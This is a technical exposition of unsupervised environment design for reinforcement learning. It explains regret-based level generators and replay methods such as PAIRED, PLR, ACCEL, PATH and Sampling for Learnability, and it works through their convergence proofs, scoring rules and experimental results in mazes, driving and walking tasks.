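Neither the 2020 theorem nor the later results of Jiang and colleagues guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. Training can fail to reach one even in a game where each agent has only two actions.

Take the earlier fork, where the robot can search only one branch, but let finding the goal be worth 1 on either side. The robot searches left with probability $p$ and the adversary hides the goal on the left with probability $q$. The robot's expected return is

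$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

and the only equilibrium is $p = q = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The best achievable return is 1 on both levels, so a regret adversary and a minimax adversary play the same game. Now let both players follow their gradients at the same time, with a learning rate of 0.1, starting close to the equilibrium:

| Step | Robot searches left ($p$) | Goal on the left ($q$) |
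|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

The players' policies cycle, as they did with best responses. Each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1 + 4 \times 0.1^2}$, or about 1.02, so the policies spiral outwards until a probability hits 0 or 1. A smaller learning rate slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it. Each player's final policy depends on where in the cycle training stops.

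*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) describes a further difficulty with neural networks. The minimax theorem assumes a table of payoffs for a finite list of policies, which the players can mix in any proportion. Training adjusts network weights, and the payoff is a complicated function of both the agent's weights and the adversary's. The theorem doesn't apply to such functions in general, and researchers know little about when gradient methods converge on them.

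### A method with a convergence proof

Monette and colleagues proved convergence for a simpler game. Their adversary has no network and builds nothing. It starts with a fixed set $\Lambda$ of $N$ levels and learns a list of probabilities $y$, one for each level. There is no antagonist either. With $x$ for the agent's weights and $s(\pi_x, \Lambda)$ for the list of its scores on the levels, such as its regret on each, the objective is

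$$\min_x \max_y\; y^{\top} s(\pi_x, \Lambda) + \alpha H(y)$$

The first term is the average score when levels occur with probabilities $y$, and $H(y)$ is the entropy of those probabilities. The entropy term gives the adversary exactly one best response to any policy, and that response changes smoothly with the policy. Without it, the adversary would put all its weight on the highest-scoring level and would jump from level to level as the agent learned.

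The algorithm, which they call NCC, works as follows:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all levels.
2. Draw levels according to $y$ and let the agent play them.
3. Score the current policy on every level in the set.
4. Move the agent's weights one small gradient step.
5. Move $y$ one much larger gradient step towards higher scores plus entropy, then adjust it to the nearest valid list of probabilities.
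6. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the best policy found along the way.

The larger step for the adversary matters as much as the entropy term. Suppose the adversary in the fork game adapts fast enough to always play its best response, with $\alpha = 0.5$. When the robot searches left with probability 0.60, the adversary puts the goal there with probability 0.40 instead of going to an extreme. With a learning rate of 0.1 again, the robot's probability falls to 0.58, then to about 0.56, and each step closes roughly a fifth of the remaining distance to one half, so the policies no longer cycle.

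The proof needs several assumptions. The number of levels and the length of episodes must be finite, and the rewards bounded. The policy must give every action at least some minimum probability $\zeta$ and change smoothly with the weights. The adversary must give every level at least some minimum probability too. The score must make the game zero-sum, as regret and the negative of the return do. The algorithm then finds weights where the gradient of $\max_y f$, with $f$ standing for the objective above, has length less than $\epsilon$. The number of iterations is at most of the order of

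$$\frac{\Delta\,\ell^3}{\alpha^2\epsilon^2} + \frac{\ell^3}{\alpha\,\epsilon^4}$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far the initial policy is from the best one and $\ell$ bounds how sharply the gradients can change. Halving $\epsilon$ can multiply the bound by 16. The formula for $\ell$ also contains $1/\zeta^2$, so cutting the minimum action probability by a factor of ten can multiply the bound by a million. It proves that training converges but is no guide to how long training will take.

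A short gradient means only that small changes to the weights would hardly improve the policy, which may still be poor. For example, a driver stuck on round tracks could satisfy the condition if every small change to its driving left it equally stuck. The theorem also applies to some policy reached during training, not necessarily the last one.

Because of the entropy term, the objective can also exceed the agent's largest regret by up to $\alpha \log N$, where $N$ is the number of levels. In the maze experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.05 and $N$ was 4,000, so the difference could be as large as 0.41, with returns between 0 and 1. A smaller $\alpha$ brings the objective closer to minimax regret but makes the guaranteed convergence slower.

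The proof's assumptions exclude most practical training. They rule out an adversary that generates levels, so the proof does not apply to PAIRED. They also rule out adding new levels during training, PPO's repeated updates on the same data, the usual adaptive optimisers, and networks with the common ReLU units, which are not smooth. Monette and colleagues dropped these restrictions in most experiments because performance was better without them, so the version they tested there is inspired by the theory but lacks its guarantee.

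The experiments used ten training runs per method in each of three environments. In mazes with 60 blocks, where a program could calculate the true regret, NCC with regret had a higher average success rate than earlier methods and did much better on the hardest solvable levels. In XLand-Minigrid, a family of grid worlds with varying tasks, NCC improved considerably on earlier work, but only when the score was learnability, $p(1-p)$ for a success rate of $p$. That score doesn't make the game zero-sum, and the listed setting for $\alpha$ was 0, so the experiment didn't meet two of the proof's requirements. In Craftax, a survival game, NCC with a generalised form of learnability beat the best earlier method, but a simpler algorithm with the same score did about as well. The maze results are the best evidence for the theory, while the results in the other two environments mostly show that a good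 score helps.

### Diagnosing a training run

A designer should log these quantities from the start:

- both agents' average returns on the adversary's levels, and the adversary's reward;
- the entropy of all three policies;
- the difficulty of the levels, such as the number of blocks, the shortest route to the goal and the share with no route;
- both agents' returns on a fixed set of levels, some easy and some hard, on which neither trains.

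A fixed set of levels is necessary because returns on the adversary's levels can fall either because the agent gets worse or because the levels get harder. Difficulty also needs more than one measure, since a maze full of blocks may have a very short route or none at all.

| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The antagonist does well, the protagonist does badly even on easy fixed levels, and the adversary's levels get simpler | The protagonist has fallen behind | Add an entropy bonus, then copying from the antagonist |
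| Both returns and the adversary's reward are near zero | The levels are impossible, or too hard for the antagonist | Check for routes to the goal, and start with fewer blocks |
| Both returns are high and the adversary's reward is near zero | The agents have mastered these levels, or the adversary has stopped exploring | Test on the hard fixed levels, and if the agents fail there, raise the adversary's entropy bonus |
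| The protagonist's return stays above the antagonist's | The antagonist no longer shows what is achievable | Let the agents swap roles, or restart the antagonist from a copy of the protagonist |
| The adversary's entropy drops early and its levels look alike | Its policy has collapsed | Raise its entropy bonus |
| The adversary's entropy stays near the maximum | It has learned little from its reward | Compare with domain randomisation, and if PAIRED is no better, drop the learned adversary |
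| Returns rise and fall repeatedly and old kinds of level come back | The players are cycling | Lower the agents' learning rate relative to the adversary's, and keep earlier policies |

Mild oscillation, like that in Jiang and colleagues' maze runs, is normal. It becomes a problem when scores on the fixed levels also swing, because the last policy may then be much worse than an earlier one. The designer should save policies regularly, choose among them by their scores on the fixed levels, and run the final test on other levels.

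## Selecting and editing levels instead of learning to generate them

Much of PAIRED's trouble comes from having to train its adversary. A much simpler adversary draws levels at random, keeps the useful ones and has the agent replay them. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced this method, usually called PLR. PLR needs no antagonist or learned generator, and it doesn't need to control how the simulator builds a level, as long as the simulator can rebuild the same level from an identifier such as a random seed.

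### How level replay works

Before each episode, the program chooses at random between a new level and one from the level buffer. It then does the following:

1. It draws the level, either from the random generator or from the buffer.
2. The agent plays the level and trains on the episode.
3. The program scores the level by how wrong the agent's predictions of its own return were.
4. It records the score and the number of the episode.
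5. If the level is new and the buffer is full, it replaces the stored level that is least likely to be replayed, provided the new level has a higher score.

Prediction errors tend to be small on levels the agent always solves or always fails, because the outcome is predictable. Levels it solves only some of the time get the highest scores.

When the program replays a level, it picks level $i$ with probability

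$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

Here $\text{rank}_i$ is the level's place when scores are sorted from highest to lowest, $C_i$ is the episode in which the agent last played it, and $c$ is the current episode. The first term gives more weight to levels with high scores, and the second to levels whose scores are stale. A level last played 400 episodes ago gets four times as much weight in the second term as one played 100 episodes ago.

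With $\beta = 0.3$, the value used in the 2021 maze experiments, the first term gives 87 per cent of its weight to the top-ranked level and 9 per cent to the next. With $\rho = 0.3$, the top level therefore accounts for about 61 per cent of replays. It seldom stays on top for long, because each replay updates its score and the score falls as the agent learns. But without the second term, most of the 4,000 levels in the buffer would hardly ever be replayed, and their scores would reflect an outdated policy. In tests on video games, replay improved results only with both terms.

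Those tests covered the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark, with 200 training levels per game and ten training runs. Agents trained with replay scored on average 28 per cent higher on unseen levels than agents that drew the same 200 levels uniformly. Much of this gain comes from one game, BigFish, where the score almost tripled. Without BigFish the average gain is 17 per cent, and the benchmark's maze game showed no gain. On a separate family of grid mazes with locked doors, an agent that replayed 6,000 levels did better than one that drew uniformly from all of the roughly 4 billion, though each method had only three runs. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) still combines score and staleness in the same way.

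### Why training on fewer levels can help

In the original method the agent also trains on the new levels, most of which are ordinary random layouts. Jiang and colleagues analysed this in 2021 as a game with two adversaries. The first chooses levels to replay and maximises regret. The second draws levels at random and has no preference among them. If replayed levels make up a share $q$ of training, the agent maximises

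$$q\,U_{\theta^1}(\pi) + (1-q)\,U_{\theta^2}(\pi)$$

where $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ are the two adversaries' levels.

They proved that an equilibrium of this game is also an approximate equilibrium of the ordinary game with one adversary, meaning that no player could gain more than a certain amount by changing its strategy. If $B$ is the largest difference between the two adversaries' rewards, that amount is $2B(1-q)$ when the single adversary has the first adversary's reward, $2Bq$ when it has the second's, and $2Bq(1-q)$ when it has the weighted sum.

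For level replay, this gives a bound on regret. Let $R^*$ be the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve, and let all returns lie in a range of width $B$. At equilibrium, the agent's policy satisfies

$$\max_\theta \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) \le R^* + 2B(1-q)$$

Such a bound follows from the agent's policy having the highest weighted return. If another policy does better by $d$ on the first adversary's levels, it must do worse by at least $dq/(1-q)$ on the random ones. That loss can't exceed $B$, so $d$ is at most $B(1-q)/q$. The first adversary picks only levels where the agent's regret is highest, so the agent's worst-case regret exceeds $R^*$ by no more than $d$. When replayed levels make up more than half of training, this bound is tighter than the published one.

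If returns lie between 0 and 1 and 95 per cent of training levels are replays, the published bound limits extra regret to 0.1. At the 50 per cent replay rate used in the 2021 experiments, the limit rises to 1, which is the maximum possible regret, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

The paper uses $p$ inconsistently. In the formal result, $p$ is the share of replayed levels, written $q$ here. In the discussion that follows, Jiang and colleagues recommend setting $p$ to 0, which makes sense only if $p$ means the share of new levels. It also has this meaning in their description of PAIRED with replay, but in their list of settings $p$ is the replay rate. The inequality in the formal result also appears to be reversed. As printed, it states that the policy's largest regret is at least $R^* - 2B(1-q)$, which is true of every policy.

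An example adapted from their proof shows how random levels can mislead the agent. It has two special levels and a large number of ordinary ones, and half of the training levels are replays.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Every other level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy C | 0.52 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Policy D | 0 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Suppose the first adversary picks levels 1 and 2 equally often, while the second almost always draws an ordinary level. Policies A and B then average 0.25 in training, and C and D average 0.26. The agent settles on an even mixture of C and D, whose regret on level 1 is 0.74. If the agent trained only on the first adversary's levels, A and B would average 0.5, and C and D would average 0.26. The largest regret of an even mixture of A and B is 0.5, which is the lowest possible.

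Jiang and colleagues therefore had the agent play new levels only so that the program could score them, and updated its weights only after replayed levels. In this robust version, all training data come from the adversary that maximises regret, so $q$ is effectively 1 and an equilibrium gives a minimax regret policy.

The result relies on several idealised assumptions. The scores must equal the true regret, and training must reach an equilibrium, which is not guaranteed. The first adversary must be free to choose the level with the highest regret in the whole parameter space, whereas a real buffer contains only levels that the random generator has produced.

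### The 2021 experiments

Jiang and colleagues tested both versions in mazes with up to 25 blocks and in the car-racing game, with ten training runs per method. The table shows average returns on the test mazes and average points on the 20 Formula One circuits. The maze agents trained for 250 million steps, except those in the last row, and the driving agents trained for 5 million.

| | Labyrinth | Maze | All eight mazes | Circuits |
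|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 26 |
| PAIRED with replay | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 293 |
| Replay | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust replay | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 534 |
| Robust replay, 500 million steps | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | – |

The car-racing results strongly support training on less data. The robust version made half as many gradient updates as ordinary replay, yet had the highest average score on every circuit among the methods in the table. Its overall average exceeded the 477 points of AttentionAgent, an earlier system that used a population of 256 agents and 8.2 billion training steps. That comparison is rough because only one training run of AttentionAgent was available.

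The evidence from the mazes is weaker. At 250 million steps, the robust version's lead over ordinary replay was about the size of the standard errors. Jiang and colleagues claim a statistically significant improvement only when the two methods had made the same number of gradient updates, which took the robust version 500 million steps, twice as many as ordinary replay. Each update on a replayed level seems to help the agent more than an update on a new one.

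Both versions needed well under 250 million training steps to surpass the results that Dennis and colleagues' PAIRED agents reached after 3 billion. However, the replay agents had a larger view, so the comparison with PAIRED at 250 million steps is fairer, and replay performed better there too. Training with replay for 250 million steps took about 100 hours, which is between the times for randomisation and PAIRED.

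The robust agent learned to solve mazes by an approximate right-hand rule, following a wall kept on its right. In a maze without loops, this eventually leads past every square, and the agent doesn't have to remember where it has been. The rule can fail when some blocks are detached from the outer wall, since the agent may then circle one group of blocks forever. Wall-following works on many mazes, including ones with longer corridors than any in training, and the agent learned it without being specifically rewarded for it.

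### Adding replay to PAIRED

Jiang and colleagues also replace the random generator with PAIRED's adversary, and call the combination replay-enhanced PAIRED, or REPAIRED. The protagonist and antagonist each have their own buffer. When the adversary builds a new level, both agents play it without training, and only the adversary learns from the difference in their returns. Each agent trains only on levels replayed from its own buffer. Because the adversary that generates levels and the one that replays them both maximise regret, an equilibrium gives a minimax regret policy whatever the proportions of new and replayed levels.

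In practice, adding replay to PAIRED doubled its average in the mazes, but the combination didn't beat randomisation there or in car racing. Plain replay from a random generator beat the combination in both settings. This may be partly because the adversary gets fewer updates when many episodes are replays, and so learns more slowly. Over longer runs, PAIRED's mazes became as complex as the replayed ones, with or without the replay buffers, but replay from a random generator found such mazes with a fraction of the gradient updates.

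### Editing levels a few blocks at a time

Level replay can find good levels but can't modify them. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced a method that does both, ACCEL, in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*. After the agent trains on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few small random changes to a copy, such as adding or removing blocks or moving the goal. The agent plays the edited copy without training on it, and ACCEL adds the copy to the buffer if its score is high enough. ACCEL may later replay and edit that copy too, so changes accumulate.

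Suppose the robot and the goal are six squares apart in the top row of an empty room, and a wall is built downwards between them one block at a time. Each block makes the shortest route two squares longer, so twelve blocks lengthen it from 6 squares to 30. If each edit places one block on a random square out of 169, it adds the next block of the wall about once in 169 tries. Building all twelve blocks takes about 2,000 tries, provided every intermediate level scores highly enough to stay in the buffer. Scattering 50 blocks at random would produce this wall about once in 5 million layouts.

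A thirteenth block would close off the goal, and the agent's regret would drop to zero. Parker-Holder and colleagues assume that small edits usually change regret only a little, but this assumption can clearly fail in mazes. The method tolerates exceptions because the agent plays every edited level before the program decides whether to keep it. But if too many edits break the level, most of that play is wasted.

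The experiments compared ACCEL with robust replay in mazes with up to 60 blocks and on a two-legged walker that has to cross stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. One version of ACCEL started from the same random levels as replay, and the other from empty rooms or easy terrain. The table gives the average success rate on 12 test mazes over five runs, and the average return on six walking tests over ten runs.

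| | Mazes | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 0.62 | 61 |
| Robust replay | 0.71 | 103 |
| ACCEL from random levels | 0.88 | 141 |
| ACCEL from simple levels | 0.90 | 203 |

In the mazes, almost all of the improvement came from editing. On the walker, starting with easy terrain helped more than editing did. Most random terrain is too hard for a beginner, and an agent that trains only on such terrain may learn to stand still, because it loses 100 points if it falls over.

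The maze agents also had to solve 51-by-51 mazes, much larger than the 15-by-15 mazes they trained on. Agents trained with ACCEL succeeded in 53 per cent of trials and those trained with robust replay in 25 per cent, while those trained with the other methods failed. The successful agents approximately followed the left-hand rule. On 101-by-101 mazes, ACCEL's success rate fell to 7 or 8 per cent and robust replay's to 4 per cent.

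A further experiment separated the effect of editing levels from the effect of playing more of them. Replacing the edits with an equal number of extra random levels gave an average success rate of 0.58 after 10,000 updates, compared with 0.79 for ACCEL. When a neural network was trained to choose edits that raise the score, the success rate was 0.74, no better than with random edits.

Editing can also make the buffer too uniform, since many of its levels may descend from the same few ancestors. In a small grid world with lava, agents did better when the buffer was larger and a tenth of the levels still came from the random generator. Parker-Holder and colleagues expect larger parameter spaces to need a mechanism that actively promotes variety.

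### How POET differs

The idea of evolving environments came partly from POET, the terrain generator of 2019. POET trains a population of agents, each paired with its own environment. It mutates the environments and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the agents, which on the walker means a return between 50 and 300. A novelty bonus pushes the terrain towards unfamiliar settings. The algorithm can also move an agent to another agent's environment, so that skills learned on one terrain can help it learn another.

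| | POET | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | a population, each paired with an environment | one |
| Which levels it keeps | those with returns in a range set by hand | those with high estimated regret |
| Result | specialists for particular terrains | one generalist |

Parker-Holder and colleagues compared the two on the five terrain settings that POET used. ACCEL's buffer gradually filled with terrain that met POET's criteria for "extremely challenging", without a novelty bonus or a hand-set range. ACCEL used less than 0.5 per cent of POET's simulation steps, though the paper's introduction gives less than 0.05 per cent. Its agents solved 12 per cent of newly sampled "extremely challenging" terrain, compared with 1 per cent for replay.

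However, on six of the hardest terrains that POET's specialists had solved, ACCEL's agents succeeded between 0 and 12 per cent of the time. Their test was stricter, because they faced a new random version of the terrain in every trial, whereas POET had solved one fixed version of each. A population of specialists may still be the better choice for someone who wants to solve one very hard environment and has enough computing power. Someone who needs to handle environments that aren't known in advance would also have to choose which specialist to use.

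### Controlling the order of edits

ACCEL edits a level as soon as the agent has trained on it, whether or not the agent has learned to solve it. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) requires the agent to master each level first. Its method, PATH, treats the parameter space as a graph in which every arrow leads from a level to a slightly harder one. In the maze, each arrow adds between one and five blocks, and every path runs from an empty room to one with 60 blocks.

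The program follows many paths at once. When the agent's average return on a level reaches a set threshold, that path moves to a random successor level. If the agent doesn't reach the threshold within a fixed number of attempts, the program abandons the path and starts another. In a second stage, it concentrates on levels with high estimated regret and starts several new paths from each one the agent masters. It also keeps returning to simple starting levels, which helps the agent retain what it has learned.

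After 20,000 updates, PATH's agents averaged a 98 per cent success rate on ten hand-made mazes, compared with about 80 per cent for ACCEL and replay, which both select levels by regret. On 1,000 random layouts, the success rates were 99.4 per cent for PATH, 97.6 for ACCEL, 97.7 for replay and 95.0 for randomisation. PATH never entered its second, adversarial stage in the mazes, so these results came entirely from its first stage, which follows a random path of increasingly difficult levels and checks for mastery at each step.

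The second stage did matter on the walker, where it began after 8,000 updates. Agents that stayed in the first stage improved quickly and then levelled off, while those that used only the second started slowly. With both stages, agents solved 11 per cent of 1,000 random terrains, compared with 4 per cent for ACCEL and 2 per cent for replay. The drawback is that the designer has to know which changes make a level harder and what return counts as mastery. For blocks and pits this is fairly easy, though adding a block can also make a maze easier by closing off a dead end.

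### Generators that learn from the agent's progress

Some researchers have kept a learned generator and given it better information. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026) represent the agent's policy to the adversary by the agent's scores on a fixed set of evaluation levels. The adversary uses these scores to choose the free parameters of the next training level, then receives new scores after the agent has trained there for a fixed number of steps. It can learn, for example, to give low steps to an agent that handles pits but not stairs.

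Its reward is different from those of the other adversaries too. If the agent's score on evaluation level $i$ changes by $\omega_i$, the adversary receives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \omega_i - \eta \cdot \text{cv}(\omega)$$

where cv is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the changes divided by the size of their mean. The second term penalises uneven progress. With three evaluation levels, gains of 0.1 on each give a total of 0.3 and no penalty. Changes of 0.4, 0 and −0.1 give the same total but a coefficient of 2.65, so with $\eta = 0.05$ the reward falls to 0.17.

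The coefficient stays the same if all the changes shrink by the same factor. When the agent is close to its best and the changes are only 0.02, 0 and −0.005, the penalty is still 0.13, which outweighs the total gain of 0.015. The adversary's reward then depends more on how even the progress is than on how much there is. The reward isn't regret either, so the minimax regret theorem doesn't apply.

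Each of the adversary's decisions requires a whole period of agent training, so it gathers experience slowly. Li and colleagues supplement this experience with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in steps. Their model generates the list of scores that an agent would probably have after training on a given level. The adversary learns from a mixture of real and generated examples. The designer can then use it to train further agents. They report better results than ACCEL and PAIRED on a lunar lander, a walker and mazes when the number of training levels is limited. The method best suits someone who has to train many similar agents, since training the first one also requires training the adversary.

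A diffusion model can also produce the levels themselves. Chung and colleagues proposed a regret-guided version in 2024, in which each noise-removal step also moves the unfinished level towards higher estimated regret. Liu and Chen class it among methods that improve the generator. It avoids training an adversary by trial and error over dozens of placements, but it needs an estimate of how small changes to a level affect the agent's regret. If that estimate is wrong, the method produces levels that only appear useful.

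### When random search is enough

Random search works if the generator produces useful levels often enough for the buffer to store some. In the 2021 maze experiments, the agent trained for 250 million steps with at most 250 steps per episode, so it played at least a million episodes, half of them on new levels. A kind of layout that occurs once in 10,000 levels would therefore appear roughly 50 times or more, and the agent could play the best examples repeatedly, but a kind that occurs once in 10 million would probably never appear.

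Sometimes even replay is unnecessary. It made little difference in the mazes with 50 blocks, where randomisation eventually did so well. Similarly, Liu and Chen found that randomisation reached 95 per cent on random layouts. An adversary can add little if the generator already produces levels like those the agent will meet.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that random search does well in mazes because regret may depend on only a few features of the layout. This would explain how replay can succeed in a space of more than $10^{47}$ levels, so the number of levels is a poor guide to whether a space is too large for random search. Random search did badly in the walker environment, which has only eight parameters, because so much of the terrain was too hard to learn from. Jiang warns in his thesis that as the space grows, the chance of drawing a useful level can shrink combinatorially.

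To choose between replay and editing, a designer can draw several thousand random levels and score them with agents from different stages of training. If a fair share of the levels score highly at every stage, replay is enough. If that share falls towards zero while the agent still fails on hand-made test levels, random search rarely finds useful levels any more, and editing is the natural next step.

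Editing requires more of the simulator than replay does. Replay needs only a seed, but changing one number in a seed usually produces an unrelated level, so the simulator must be able to alter blocks or terrain settings directly. Editing also benefits from a simple starting level. An empty room works for a maze, but in hide-and-seek it leaves the hider nowhere to hide, so the easiest levels may need more elaborate layouts.

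## Scoring levels when the best possible return is unknown

Replay and editing both need a score to decide which levels to keep. The robustness theorems assume this score is the agent's true regret, which is the best achievable return minus the agent's own. A program can estimate the agent's return by letting it play, but the best achievable return is much harder to find. In a plain maze, it follows from the length of the shortest route. In most other tasks, someone would have to train a separate agent on the level until it stopped improving. A maze run of 250 million steps with replay includes at least half a million new levels, so training a separate agent on each would take almost a year, even at one minute per level.

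Programs therefore estimate regret from the returns the agent has earned on the level and the value network's predictions of those returns, both of which training already produces.

### Positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo

The original replay method scored levels by the average size of the value network's errors, whether the agent did better or worse than predicted. Jiang and colleagues replaced this score in 2021 because it doesn't generally correspond to regret and can push long-term training towards policies with highly variable results. Their two replacement scores became standard.

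Let $V_t$ be the network's prediction, at step $t$, of the return still to come. The one-step error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

For an episode of $T$ steps, positive value loss (PVL) is

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \max\left(\sum_{k=t}^{T-1} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k,\ 0\right)$$

The inner sum is PPO's usual estimate of the advantage. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the estimate relies on rewards received rather than later predictions. At $\lambda = 1$, the inner sum is the return from step $t$ onwards minus $V_t$. PVL counts the inner sum only at steps where the agent did better than predicted.

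Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) uses the highest return the agent has ever earned on the level, $R_{\max}$, as a stand-in for the best achievable return:

$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left(R_{\max} - V_t\right)$$

An example episode has three steps with predictions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, no discounting and $\lambda = 1$. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the end if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It has solved the level before, so $R_{\max}$ is 1.

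| | Return minus prediction at each step | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Failure | −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The failed episode adds nothing to PVL, even though regret should measure failure on a solvable level. MaxMC is the same whether the agent solves the level or fails. If the agent had never solved the level, $R_{\max}$ would be 0 and the MaxMC score after the failure would be −0.4.

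Jiang and colleagues warned that PVL is a heavily biased estimate, because it compares predictions with what the current policy achieves, and that policy may be poor. MaxMC removes some of this bias. It needs an adjustment when rewards arrive throughout the episode, as in car racing, because $R_{\max}$ covers the whole episode while $V_t$ covers only the remainder. For the car-racing experiments, Jiang and colleagues therefore subtracted only the first prediction, $V_0$.

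### What the scores turned out to measure

For three years, most researchers assumed that these scores were close enough to regret. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *No Regrets*. They built JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot drives to a goal across an 11-by-11-metre map of obstacles. The robot observes laser range readings up to 6 metres, the direction of its goal and its own speed. JaxNav is closer to real robot navigation than a grid maze is, and its robot sees even less of the layout than an agent in a maze does.

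They took the best agent from their runs of replay with MaxMC and had it play random levels. From these they chose 2,500 levels, divided equally among ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. The agent then played every level again for 512 steps in each of ten parallel copies, and they compared the average scores with the agent's success rate $p$ and with learnability, $p(1-p)$.

MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered ranked alongside the useful ones. The paper's abstract states that the scores correlate with success rate and not with regret, which is a stronger claim than the correlation analysis makes. That analysis covers one trained agent in one environment.

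The contents of the level buffers support the stronger claim. Rutherford and colleagues tracked them through training in three runs per method:

| | Average success rate | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with PVL | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Replay with MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Random levels | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Levels chosen for learnability | 0.59 | 0.22 |

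The maximum learnability is 0.25. Levels in the replay and ACCEL buffers were no more learnable than random levels, and the agent solved them more often. A level that the agent almost always solves also has low regret, so the scores had failed at their original purpose of finding high-regret levels.

Rutherford and colleagues suggest that poor value estimates are the cause. When a robot sees little of the map, its value network can't distinguish easy layouts from hard ones early on. A simplified calculation shows how this could produce their result. Suppose success gives a reward of 1, failure gives 0, and the network makes the same prediction $V$ at every step. PVL is then $1 - V$ after a success and 0 after a failure, so it averages $p(1-V)$, where $p$ is the success rate. MaxMC is $1 - V$ on any level the agent has solved at least once.

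If the network's prediction $V$ equaled each level's success rate $p$, PVL would equal learnability and MaxMC would equal the true regret, $1-p$. When the predictions are inaccurate, both scores can fail in practice even if their formulas are right in principle. For example, if the network predicts 0.85 on every level, PVL averages $0.15p$, which is highest on the levels the agent always solves, and MaxMC is 0.15 on every level the agent has solved at least once.

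### Learnability and regret

On a solvable level with only two outcomes, worth 1 and 0, learnability and regret rank levels very differently:

| Success rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (solvable level) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Learnability is highest on levels where the agent succeeds half the time, whereas regret is highest where it always fails. The reasoning is that $p$ is the chance of a successful episode to learn from and $1-p$ is the room left for improvement. Georgios Tzannetos and colleagues derived the formula in 2023 for two simple learning problems, where choosing the level with the highest learnability gives the largest expected improvement at the next step. The formula also agrees with the earlier example of a level that depends on a single choice, where the agent improves at a rate proportional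 to the square of learnability.

Learnability has a practical advantage on unsolvable levels, which score 0 without having to be identified as unsolvable. However, a solvable level the agent has never solved also scores 0. The minimax regret theorems don't apply to learnability, because an adversary that maximises it need not choose the level where the agent does worst. High-scoring levels are useful to the agent now, and any robustness at the end has to come from the agent gradually working through the harder ones.

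### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues' method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), measures success rates directly instead of estimating anything from the value network. With its default settings it works like this:

1. The program generates 5,000 random levels.
2. The current agent plays each of them for 2,000 steps without training.
3. The program calculates $p(1-p)$ for every level and puts the 1,000 highest-scoring ones in the buffer.
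4. The agent trains for 50 updates. Each update uses 256 levels, half drawn evenly from the buffer and half newly generated.
5. The program discards the buffer and starts again from step 1.

Unlike the replay loop, SFL doesn't carry old scores forward, so it needs no correction for stale ones.

The experiments covered JaxNav with one robot, JaxNav with four robots, grid mazes with 60 walls, and XLand-Minigrid, where each task has its own rules and goal. Rutherford and colleagues trained ten runs per method on single-robot JaxNav and the mazes, and five on four-robot JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. They compared SFL with randomisation, replay and, except in XLand-Minigrid, ACCEL. Their main measure was success on the levels where each agent does worst.

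With one robot, all methods had similar average success over random levels, but SFL did better on the worst ones. In the mazes, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed layouts, and SFL again did best on the worst levels. With four robots, SFL beat the other methods on both hand-designed and random maps, and in XLand-Minigrid it beat randomisation and replay on both measures. SFL's advantage in the mazes disappeared when the test levels had half as many walls.

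A further test with one robot shows that regret itself wasn't the problem. Rutherford and colleagues ran the same procedure with the score $1-p$, using only levels they knew to be solvable, where this score is close to true regret. This was the only method that matched SFL on both the worst levels and the hand-designed ones. Without the solvability check, it performed poorly because it filled the buffer with impossible levels.

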